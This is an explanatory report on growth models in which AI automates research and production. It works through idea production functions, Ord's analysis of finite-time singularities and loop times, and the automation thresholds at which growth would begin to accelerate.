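# Growth models with automated AI research: thresholds, critical mass and the timing of a growth takeoff

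## What determines how fast an economy grows in the long run?

Growth models with automated AI research describe what happens to economic growth when artificial intelligence takes over part of the work of finding new ideas. Most theories of long-run growth lead to a steady rate, because economists built their equations to fit the fact that income per person in a rich country rises by a couple of per cent a year, decade after decade. With different numbers, the same equations produce growth that speeds up. Which path an economy follows depends on how strongly better technology feeds back into more research, compared with how fast new ideas get harder to find. Automated research matters because it could strengthen that feedback. Most of the theory behind this comparison dates from the 1950s to the 1990s, and very little of it was about AI.

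### Why more machines are not enough

Economists describe an economy with a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. A common version is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponent α lies between zero and one and is typically a third for rich countries. The term A is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of capital and labour. It rises when people find better uses for existing machines and workers, and in growth models it stands for the stock of useful ideas.

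An economy cannot grow forever just by building more machines, because breakdowns increase faster than output. With A and L fixed and α at one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%. Doubling output takes eight times as many machines, which means eight times as many breakdowns.

Suppose, for illustration, that A and L both equal 1, people save a fifth of output to build machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. With one unit of capital, output is 1, saving is 0.2 and wear is 0.05, so the capital stock grows by 15% in a year. With eight units, output is 2, and saving and wear are both 0.4, so growth stops. If people then double their saving rate, output grows to about 2.8 and stops again.

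Robert Solow showed in 1956 that accumulating physical objects cannot sustain exponential growth by itself, as Jones (2019) recounts in *Paul Romer*. In Solow's model, lasting growth comes only from improvements in productivity, A, which occur without anyone working to produce them.

When A rises steadily, capital grows too, because better technology raises output and people save part of the extra output, which is invested in machines. The economy can then settle on a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate, with output and capital growing equally fast. Output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1−α. If α is one third, each percentage point of growth in A adds one and a half points to growth in output per person. Long-run growth in output per person therefore depends on what makes A grow.

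### Why ideas are different

Economists call a machine, a worker or a litre of fuel rival because it can serve only one use at a time. Ideas are nonrival, so any number of people can use the same idea at once without leaving less of it for anyone else. Jones gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, a little sugar and a few salts that, in the right proportions, saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once somebody had discovered the recipe, it could save any number of children every year.

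A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical factory next door and staffing it with identical workers, without having to invent the product again. In the production function, doubling people and machines therefore doubles output even if ideas stay the same, and better ideas raise output further.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrates the argument with numbers. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. One factory with 100 workers can make 100,000 of these drives a year, and adding a second factory with another 100 workers doubles the storage produced. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design, 20,000 hours, and designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, the two factories would produce three times as much storage as one factory making the original drive. Economists call this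 increasing returns to scale, because doubling every input, including design hours, more than doubles output.

Because ideas are nonrival, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. To make every worker more productive with computers, an economy needs a computer for each of them, but the spreadsheet has to be invented only once. The total stock of ideas is much easier to increase than the number per person.

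### Where new ideas come from

Romer aimed to explain the growth of A within the model. Firms hire researchers because a patent or secrecy lets them temporarily sell a new product for more than it costs to make. This profit matters because paying every worker and machine the full value of what they add would use up all the revenue and leave nothing for the inventor. Other researchers can still study the patent, which makes their work more productive.

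With R for research input and δ for a constant that sets the productivity of research, the model's equation for new ideas is

dA/dt = δ R A

The left-hand side is the flow of new ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δR. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces the same percentage growth indefinitely, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer measured R as human capital, roughly years of education and training. He argued that an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer a century ago because of everything people have discovered since, which is why A also appears on the right-hand side.

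Steady growth in Romer's model depends on new knowledge being produced in exact proportion to the existing stock of knowledge, which need not be the case. Romer wrote that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were shrinking. He considered whether they would shrink to be an empirical question that the theory could not settle.

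Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this link between the size of the research effort and the growth rate. Research effort had risen for decades, but productivity growth had not. If research input grows 4% a year, it doubles in under 18 years, and by the equation above the growth rate should double just as often.

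In the 2019 review, Jones adds a more theoretical complaint. If a model assumes that constant research effort produces constant percentage growth, the economy would grow steadily even if ideas were as rival as lorries. The nonrivalry of ideas, which was Romer's real discovery, is then unnecessary to explain steady growth. Dropping the strict proportionality addresses both complaints.

### The idea production function

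The repaired equation is the one on which most later models of automated research depend:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The duplication parameter λ measures how much the output of new ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas produced in a year. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more ideas, for instance because rival laboratories are chasing the same discovery.

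The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. When β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation reduces to Romer's. When β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help people make new ones, but not enough for a fixed research force to sustain the same percentage growth. When β is above 1, earlier discoveries make new ones harder to find, because people have already made the easy ones and this outweighs the help they get from knowing more. Many papers write φ for 1−β.

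The balanced growth rate follows in a few steps. Divide both sides by A to get the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = δ R^λ / A^β

For g_A to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research input grows at rate g_R, the top grows at λ times g_R. The bottom grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives λ g_R = β g_A, and therefore

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

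In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research input, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. This path is stable when β is positive, because the same research input then produces slower growth when technology is more advanced. If technology gets ahead of the path, its growth slows until research input catches up, and if it falls behind, its growth speeds up.

The value of r is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An estimate for the whole economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that β = 3.1. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call this work the most extensive study of the question. If λ = 1, r is then about 0.32. Doubling all the research ever done raises technology by 25%, and doubling technology takes between eight and nine times the cumulative research (own arithmetic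 from the formula).

With the same values, research input that grows 4% a year raises productivity by 0.32 × 4%, or about 1.3% a year. Once capital has adjusted, output per person grows about 1.9% a year. This is close to the 2% a year that Jones gives for US GDP per person over the past 150 years, but it is a weak test of the model because β was estimated from US growth and research data.

If the number of researchers stops growing, productivity growth slows towards zero. In the same example, with research input held constant from some year on, productivity growth starts at 1.3% a year, halves after 25 years and is below 0.3% after a century (again this report's own arithmetic). Technology keeps improving, but the percentage gain shrinks each year because the same number of people are working on ever harder problems.

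In a semi-endogenous growth model, growth comes from research inside the model, but steady growth requires ever more research input, and the model does not explain where that input comes from. If researchers are people, the research force cannot grow faster than the population forever. With a population that grows 1% a year, the formula gives long-run productivity growth of only about 0.3% a year. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) concludes that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, helped by longer schooling and a rising share of effort going into research across the world, neither of which can increase without limit.

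People often find the link to population odd, and Jones grants that economists still debate it. Luxembourg has fewer inventors than Germany but is not poorer for it, because it uses ideas from Germany and everywhere else. The relevant population is therefore that of all the countries that do research and share the results. β also need not stay constant. Jones compares the search for ideas to a diamond mine, where rich veins lie between poor ones and the diamonds may one day run out.

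### Elasticities, and what happens when a machine takes over a task

The exponents in these equations are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another while everything else stays the same. For example, if a farm's harvest equals the square root of ploughing times the square root of weeding, one per cent more ploughing gives about half a per cent more harvest, so the elasticity of the harvest with respect to ploughing is one half.

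In the idea production function, λ is the elasticity of new ideas to research input, and 1−β is their elasticity to the existing stock of ideas. At β = 3.1, 1−β is −2.1, so a 1% larger stock cuts the flow of new ideas by about 2.1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this second elasticity to classify growth paths when all outside inputs are fixed. Growth fades if the elasticity is below one, stays constant if it is exactly one, as in the 1990 model, and accelerates if it is above one. With constant exponents, accelerating growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the stock of ideas in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. The historical elasticity is far below one, so growth can accelerate only if something else feeds technology back into research.

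Automation is the obvious candidate, and its effect depends on another elasticity, the elasticity of substitution θ, which measures how easily one input or task replaces another. If ploughing becomes 1% cheaper relative to weeding, a farmer who wants the best harvest for the money will buy θ per cent more ploughing relative to weeding. Left and right shoes have a θ of zero, because a discount on left shoes won't make anyone buy more left shoes than right ones. Perfect substitutes have an infinite θ. When θ = 1, the production function is Cobb-Douglas, the form used so far for both the farm and the economy.

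When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs, θ, is below one, the scarce input limits total output. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food. When it was scarce, people spent a much larger share of their income on it, because other goods are a poor replacement for a meal. They also report that most estimates of θ between capital and labour are well below one. If that is right, the ordinary Cobb-Douglas function overstates how easily capital can replace labour, and adding machines to a fixed labour force eventually brings output close to a ceiling instead of only slowing its growth.

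That picture treats capital and labour each as a single input. In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira proposed a model in which production consists of many tasks. People can do all of the tasks but machines can do only some, and automation means that machines become able to do more of them.

The farm in the earlier example now has two workers, one on each task, and a harvest of 1. When a tractor takes over the ploughing, both workers move to weeding. The table shows the harvest for different amounts of machine ploughing, where 1 is the amount one worker used to do (own arithmetic from the standard formulas).

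| Machine ploughing | Harvest, θ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Harvest, θ = 0.5 | Harvest, θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 200 | 20 | 3.96 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4.0 | 2 |

In the first row the farm has twice the ploughing and twice the weeding, so the harvest doubles whatever θ is. In the later rows, the harvest depends on θ. With Cobb-Douglas tasks, each hundredfold increase in machine work multiplies the harvest by ten, without limit. At θ = 0.5 the harvest never exceeds 4, however many tractors the farm buys, because there is a limit to how much weeding two people can do.

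Moving the second worker also matters, because the ceiling at θ = 0.5 would have been 2 if that worker had stayed idle. Automation thus raises output in two ways, as machines do more of the automated task and people move to the tasks that remain. Trammell and Korinek relay a result from Philippe Aghion and colleagues that when θ is below one and capital is plentiful, automating more tasks has the same effect on output as making workers more productive, because each worker now covers fewer tasks. They also mention a reading in which steady automation has been part of steady economic growth for centuries. If so, AI might only continue that trend.

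For a whole economy, let f be the automation share, the fraction of tasks that machines can do, weighted by importance. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output is proportional to K^f L^(1−f), provided that machines are plentiful enough to take over every task they can do, so the automation share is the exponent on capital. Doubling the machines raises output by 41% at f = 0.5, by 87% at f = 0.9 and by 100% at f = 1, where the diminishing returns that stopped growth in Solow's model disappear. At f = 1, saving alone can keep the economy growing, even without new ideas, as long as machines produce more than enough to replace themselves. With θ below one, automation does not gradually raise an exponent on capital in this way. Output has a ceiling as long as any task needs people, though the ceiling rises as fewer such tasks remain.

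### More output, more machines

For most of history, higher output led to a larger population. Better harvests fed more children, some of whom grew up to have ideas that improved later harvests. Jones cites work by Michael Kremer, which found that over thousands of years growth was faster when the population was larger. Families in rich countries no longer have more children when output rises, so higher output no longer increases the supply of human researchers as it once did.

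A later survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), begins its analysis with the point that capital, unlike labour, accumulates with output. An economy that produces twice as much can save twice as much and build twice as many computers each year. This has little effect on R while people do all the research. Once machines can do research tasks, higher output increases research input, which produces more ideas, which raise output again.

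## What counts as a change of growth regime?

People use the words "takeoff", "explosion" and "singularity" for four different possible results of automated research. Growth might speed up for a while and then return to its old rate. It might settle at a higher steady rate. It might keep speeding up without limit, or speed up so fast that output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. All four can look alike in the first years.

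### Four outcomes

Suppose AI tools made the world's researchers ten times as productive overnight and then never improved again. With the values used earlier (λ = 1, β = 3.1, research input growing 4% a year), productivity growth would jump from 1.3% to 13% a year. It would then fall to about 3.3% after ten years and 2.2% after twenty, and eventually return to 1.3% (own arithmetic from the idea production function). Technology would end up about twice as advanced as it would have been otherwise, but its long-run growth rate would be the same. Economists call this a level effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that a one-off increase in the automation of research has only a level effect if the elasticity of substitution θ is below one and ideas get harder to find, because human researchers remain the scarce input.

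Growth stays higher only if research input keeps growing at a higher rate. If AI permanently raised the growth of effective research input from 4% to 14% a year, long-run productivity growth would rise from 1.3% to 4.5% a year (own arithmetic). In one model by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. Even a fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher constant rate. The Industrial Revolution was a change of this kind, and Trammell and Korinek note that it raised world growth from near zero to more than 2% a year.

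The growth rate can also rise without limit while staying finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a "Type I" growth explosion. In their example, machines do all the work of producing goods, so output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is output per unit of K. Suppose people save 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and a machine initially produces half its value in a year. If A grows 2% a year, output grows 7% in the first year, 17% after 35 years and 37% after 70 (own arithmetic).

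In a "Type II" explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date. This can happen when machines do all the research and each discovery makes the next ones easier. Predictions of a "singularity date" often don't specify the type. Aghion and colleagues interpret the writer Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the date around 2045, as predicting Type I.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

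A single equation produces steady growth, slowing growth and growth that reaches infinity:

dA/dt = k A^p

The constant k sets the initial pace, and p is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the stock of ideas once all feedback is included. With fixed research input, p equals 1−β, so it is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. If better technology increases research input, p is higher.

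To solve the equation, move everything with A to one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate. If p is not exactly one, the result is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p) k t]^(1/(1−p))

where A₀ is the starting value. When p is below one, the bracket grows steadily and A grows like a power of time. For example, at p = ½ it grows with the square of time, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. When p is above one, 1−p is negative, so the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at a finite date, where A becomes infinite. At p = 1 the solution is the familiar exponential, A₀ e^(kt), with constant growth.

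The table shows three economies whose technology starts at 1 and initially grows 2% a year, with the growth rate at each date in brackets. The figures are my own calculations from the solutions above.

| Year | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 10 | 1.21 (1.8%) | 1.22 (2%) | 1.25 (2.5%) |
| 25 | 1.56 (1.6%) | 1.65 (2%) | 2 (4%) |
| 45 | 2.10 (1.4%) | 2.46 (2%) | 10 (20%) |
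| 49 | 2.22 (1.3%) | 2.66 (2%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.25 (1.3%) | 2.72 (2%) | infinite |

### Three dates

The explosion condition for this equation is p > 1. The economy with p = 2 meets it in year 0, so that is its crossing date, even though it is then growing at the same rate as the other two economies. Ten years later, its technology is only about 2% ahead of the exponential economy's, a gap that an ordinary boom or recession could hide. Its growth rate passes 30% a year in year 47, and the solution diverges in year 50.

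Discussions of a takeoff often treat these dates as one. In this example, an observer who waited for 30% growth to conclude that the regime had changed would be nearly 47 years late. The time from 30% growth to infinity depends only on p, and is a little over three years at p = 2 and 33 years at p = 1.1 (own arithmetic).

High growth is also possible without crossing the threshold. If a one-time improvement raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33% a year before returning to normal. A fully automated economy with unchanging technology could grow 30% a year indefinitely if its machines were productive enough. An observer therefore cannot identify the regime from growth statistics alone.

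### When does faster and faster growth reach infinity?

With the equation dA/dt = kA^p, accelerating growth always ends in infinity, because every p above one gives a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this depends on the choice of equation. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, replaces kA^p with any positive function f(A) and calculates how long the climb takes. From level A, it takes a time of dA/f(A) to rise by a small amount dA. The time for the whole climb is the sum of these small times:

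t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, technology reaches infinity at that date. If the integral grows without limit, technology is finite at every date.

At p = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take forever. At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table above, the first takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings takes 50 years in total.

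The function f(A) = A log A lies between these cases. The growth rate is log A, so each doubling is quicker than the last. But the time for the nth doubling shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The economy that automates only the production of goods behaves similarly. Ord describes this kind of growth as neglected, although it falls within the Type I class that Aghion and colleagues had defined.

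The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored this boundary earlier. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers producing the knowledge that makes computers faster. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, because knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), a growth rate of 1 + log x for a quantity x gives double-exponential growth without a singularity, but squaring that rate restores the singularity.

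Ord gives one way an economy's growth could follow A log A exactly. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with log A because researchers learn a little from one another. He concedes that this holds only in a narrow range of cases, and that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate effort or ideas become harder to find. On its own, this argument would matter little outside mathematics.

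### A research loop takes time

All these equations assume that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help to build its successor. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time that one cycle of this feedback loop takes.

If every loop takes the same time, technology cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only a finite number of loops can finish before then and each adds a finite amount. For example, if technology, A, starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one year. If it instead rises by A² at the end of each year, it reaches 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five (own arithmetic). Growth keeps accelerating, but technology stays finite. The same is true if loops get shorter but always take at least some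 minimum time.

Ord then lets the loop times shrink towards zero and proves that technology reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the loop times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Larger gains cannot make up for loops that shrink too slowly. Suppose the first loop takes a month, the next half a month and the next a third of a month. A thousand loops take about seven and a half months and a million take about fourteen (own arithmetic), but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies technology by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, infinitely many loops fit into about 100 months, and technology reaches infinity even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to it.

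Ord credits the simplest example to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI does the work of making computers faster. Each time computing speed doubles, the AI also works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, the next half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

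Now suppose that no loop can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unaffected, because even the fifth takes a month and a half, and speed reaches 32 times its initial value after 46.5 months. The sixth doubling would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, speed is 64 times its initial value. Speed then grows at a constant rate, doubling every month, or about 4,100-fold a year. By the end of the fifth year it is 260,000 times its initial value (own arithmetic).

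The long-run growth rate therefore depends heavily on the minimum loop time. If each loop doubles speed, a six-month minimum would mean that speed eventually quadruples every year, while a one-year minimum would mean that it only doubles. Growth also depends on how much each loop adds. Once loops reach their minimum time, a constant percentage gain per loop gives exponential growth, and a constant absolute gain gives linear growth. If the percentage gain keeps rising from loop to loop, the growth rate keeps rising too.

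Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time for each round of improvement. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the initial training of a large AI model takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the software that controls how it works on a task, but those gains would probably run out quickly without changes to the model itself. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI replaces human labour, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off as technology approaches some limit.

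### What modellers mean by infinity

Solomonoff's own model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is a pair of differential equations with no minimum loop time. Computing costs halve every four years when the research community is as large as the human one, and they fall faster as AI researchers join. The model reaches infinity in a finite time that depends on annual spending. If a year's spending at the initial price buys as much computing power as the whole human computer science community has, this takes 4.62 years. It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth.

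Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations" near the point where they occur, and that the assumption most likely to fail was the continued exponential fall in computing costs. He still thought the scientific community, including machines, would very likely grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years in his middle case.

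Ord reads singularities the same way and is not sure that anyone in the field takes them literally. An exponential can describe the growth of an animal population well until food runs short, and a hyperbola can likewise describe the early part of a process that later levels off. In the table above, an economy that follows the p = 2 path for 49 years and then stops has improved its technology fiftyfold. Aghion and colleagues list several things that could end such a path early, including tasks that machines cannot do, ideas that become too hard to find, and physical limits such as the maximum efficiency of a power plant.

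Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Engineers rate machines by the average time between failures, so a perfectly reliable machine has an infinite rating. Ord points out that something similar is true of the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR, based on how long a task takes a skilled person. An AI system that never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack abilities the test does not cover.

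Whether progress seems to accelerate can also depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but because the Elo scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Economists have less freedom to choose a scale because they define technology by its effect on output.

### Do slow loops change the economic conclusions?

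The explosion condition still applies when loops take time. If p is above one, each loop of a given length adds a larger percentage than the previous one, so growth accelerates. The model no longer reaches infinity at a finite date, but economists who study a growth takeoff mainly want to know whether growth will speed up, and by how much before something stops it.

Loop time can still change the forecast. The table shows what happens in the p = 2 economy, whose technology initially grows 2% a year, if technology improves only at the end of each loop (own arithmetic).

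| Length of one loop | Growth passes 30% a year | Technology in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| none (continuous) | year 47 | infinite |
| 1 year | about year 50 | 18 |
| 10 years | between years 80 and 90 | 4.1 |

One-year loops delay 30% growth by only about three years, so Ord's argument removes the infinity but barely changes the economic conclusion. Ten-year loops delay the same growth rate by more than three decades. This example probably exaggerates the delay, because real research projects overlap and some results are useful before the whole loop ends. Even so, a continuous equation is a much better guide to software that developers can update every few months than to chip factories or power stations that take years to build.

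Slow loops also make it risky to infer a singularity from rising growth rates. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating but the measure never becomes infinite. Yet a hyperbola fitted to the first two months would reach infinity in the third, because its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before infinity, so the rate doubles when that time halves (own arithmetic).

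The doubling time, the usual measure of the speed of AI progress, is not enough to identify a change of growth regime either, because it combines the length of a loop with the gain it produces. A loop that takes one second and doubles a system's ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling times can therefore shrink towards zero while the length of the loop stays the same. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times (how long each loop takes), especially for the main stages of training.

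He also argues that no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out a singularity, because the integral test depends on what happens as technology goes to infinity. This objection applies less to Cunningham and colleagues' rule that growth accelerates when the elasticity of new ideas to existing ideas is above one. If the elasticity stays above one while technology improves a thousandfold, growth accelerates over that whole range, whatever happens afterwards. A thousandfold improvement would matter far more to an economy than whether there was eventually a singularity.

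Ord does not conclude that slower loops would make AI progress manageable. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. Productivity growth would jump from today's 1.3% a year to 13% (own arithmetic) and stay there for as long as the speed-up lasted.

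## How can automated research tip an economy into accelerating growth?

Growth accelerates when better technology leads to enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β = 3.1 and λ = 1, every 1% improvement in technology must raise research input by more than 3.1%. Whether automated research can do this depends on the share of research that machines can do and how easily the economy can produce more machines.

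### When machines do some or all of the research

In the model that Aghion and colleagues first circulated in October 2017, people make all the goods, and people and machines share the research. Research tasks substitute poorly for each other, so the elasticity of substitution θ is below one.

If machines can do half of all research tasks and that share never rises, automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because the tasks left to people still limit the pace of research. A laboratory with unlimited computers and three technicians, for example, can run only as many experiments as the technicians can manage.

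In the model, if θ were above one, laboratories could do research without people, and under fairly general conditions buying machines would be enough to make growth explode, even if nobody automated another task. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues treat θ below one as the natural case.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at a higher rate, because automation has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This requires the stock of machines to grow faster than the effective research force, which is difficult when ideas quickly get harder to find. With β = 3.1 and a population that grows 1% a year, machines become the scarce input if automation adds more than about 0.5% a year to the effective research force. Faster automation makes no difference in the long run, so productivity growth rises from 0.32% a year to at most 0.48% (own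 arithmetic).

Once machines do all the research, research input is the stock of machines, K. People still make all the goods in this model, so output rises in proportion to technology, and the stock of machines rises with output. A 1% improvement in technology therefore raises research input by about 1%. This is enough to accelerate growth only if β is below one, meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier. At β = 3.1 and with a constant population, growth slows even though machines do all the research.

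Aghion and colleagues discuss why AI might or might not lower β. Ideas may get harder to find partly because each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier, and an AI system could absorb far more of what is known. But if people have already found the best ideas, AI faces the same problem. In their comparison of research to fishing, better fishermen help, but AI "would not change what is in the pond".

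### The explosion condition

Machines in a real economy also help to produce goods, including more machines, which makes the feedback stronger. Aghion and colleagues include this effect in another example, which sets θ = 1 in both production and research. There, growth can become hyperbolic even if people still do some of the work. If machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is ½, the feedback is twice as strong as hyperbolic growth requires.

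Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong, though the condition did not change. He credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an AI model.

To apply it to a partly automated economy, let α be capital's share in production, so that 1% more machines raise output by α%, and let γ be capital's share in research. Suppose machines take over a fraction f_Y of people's work in production and a fraction f_A of their work in research, weighted by importance. The share of production that depends on people then falls from 1−α to (1−α)(1−f_Y), and the share of research that depends on machines rises from γ to γ + f_A(1−γ).

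Suppose technology improves by 1% in an economy where capital's share in production, α, is 0.4. Output immediately rises 1%. If people save a constant fraction of their income, the stock of machines eventually rises 1% too, which raises output by another 0.4%. The stock of machines then grows by a further 0.4%, which adds 0.16% to output, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … is 1/0.6, so the economy ends up with about 1.67% more output and 1.67% more machines. With automation, the sum becomes 1/[(1−α)(1−f_Y)], which is larger because each round adds a larger fraction of the previous round's gain.

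Research input rises by this percentage multiplied by machines' share in research. Growth accelerates if the increase is larger than β:

[γ + f_A(1−γ)] / [(1−α)(1−f_Y)] > β

Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives the explosion condition for an economy with one research sector:

β(1−α)(1−f_Y) < γ + f_A(1−γ)

The left-hand side is the drag. It combines β with 1−α, which measures how much production depends on people, who can't be manufactured. Automating production, f_Y, reduces this dependence. The right-hand side is the feedback. It includes γ because laboratories already buy computers and instruments, so a richer economy does somewhat more research per researcher. Automating research, f_A, adds the tasks that people do now to this feedback.

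If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If the drag is larger, steady growth requires a growing population. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition in a more compact form that also allows for duplicated effort. When λ is below one, the right-hand side must be multiplied by λ, so the outcome depends on the returns to research, r = λ/β, not on λ and β separately.

The derivation assumes that the stock of machines keeps pace with output. In an accelerating economy, the stock falls behind because people need time to save and build. The threshold is the same in a proper proof that allows for this lag, but growth accelerates later than the derivation suggests.

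### How much automation is enough?

This example uses β = 3.1, a labour share in production of 0.6 and a capital share in research of 0.1. Without further automation, the drag is 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86 and the feedback is 0.1, so the economy is far from the threshold. The table shows how different kinds of automation would change these values (own calculations from the condition).

| Research automated | Production automated | Drag | Feedback | Result |
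|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.86 | 0.10 | no acceleration |
| 100% | 0% | 1.86 | 1.00 | no acceleration |
| 100% | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | threshold |
| 64% | 64% | 0.67 | 0.67 | threshold |
| 0% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 | threshold |

Automating all research but no production falls far short of tipping an economy into accelerating growth. If research is fully automated, about 46% of the work people do in the rest of the economy must be automated too. If both are automated equally, the threshold is about 64% for each.

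Each percentage point of production automation moves the economy about twice as far toward the threshold as a point of research automation. It reduces the drag by 0.0186, while a point of research automation adds only 0.009 to the feedback. Research automation can raise the feedback to at most 1 in this example, while production automation can reduce the drag to zero. But production includes cooking, building, nursing and driving, so 46% of it is far more work than all of research.

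The further an economy is past the threshold, the sooner growth takes off. Suppose productivity is growing 1.3% a year, population is constant and machines keep pace with output. If 65% of both sectors is automated, just above the threshold, the equation reaches infinity after about 475 years. At 70% it takes about 80 years, and at 80% about 21 years (own arithmetic). These times are not forecasts, because they ignore how long it takes to build the machines and the jump in output when automation first arrives.

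An economy just below the threshold can also end up growing fast. If research is fully automated and population grows 1% a year, long-run growth in output per person is 1.2% a year with no extra automation of production, 3.3% with 30% and 8.6% with 40% (own arithmetic). But apart from the initial jump, growth approaches these rates very slowly, because it depends on population growth to rise.

### One index for both kinds of automation

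A technology that automates research will probably automate other work too. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task up to a certain complexity, called the automation index, in both production and research. The index rises exponentially, much as computing power has.

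Under their Proposition 11, technology and output reach infinity at a finite date once the index passes a threshold. In the terms used here, it passes the threshold when the automated share of research is larger than β times the share of production that people still do. This is the same condition as before, except that the shares include everything machines already do. At β = 3.1, the threshold is 76% if both automated shares are equal. If research tasks are more complex and machines can do only half of them at the threshold, machines must be able to do 84% of production (own arithmetic).

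The proposition assumes that θ is one, the saving rate is constant, a fixed fraction of machines goes to research, and machines never wear out. Growth also explodes in Korinek and Suh's simulation of an economy where people choose how much to save and θ in goods production need not be one.

The index rises regardless of what happens in the economy, so the model makes an explosion hard to avoid. If machines took over a modest 2% of the remaining human work each year in both sectors, the economy in the earlier example would pass the 64% threshold after about 50 years (own arithmetic). Some tasks could stay human forever without preventing an explosion, as long as their combined importance shrank towards zero. However, Korinek and Suh think that scarce inputs such as minerals would probably limit both production and research eventually.

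### Automating only production or only research

Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research, because machines could build more machines without human help. f_Y in the explosion condition would then be 1, so the drag would disappear and even a small feedback would be enough to meet the condition. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within five or twenty years, without automated research, and find growth around ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario.

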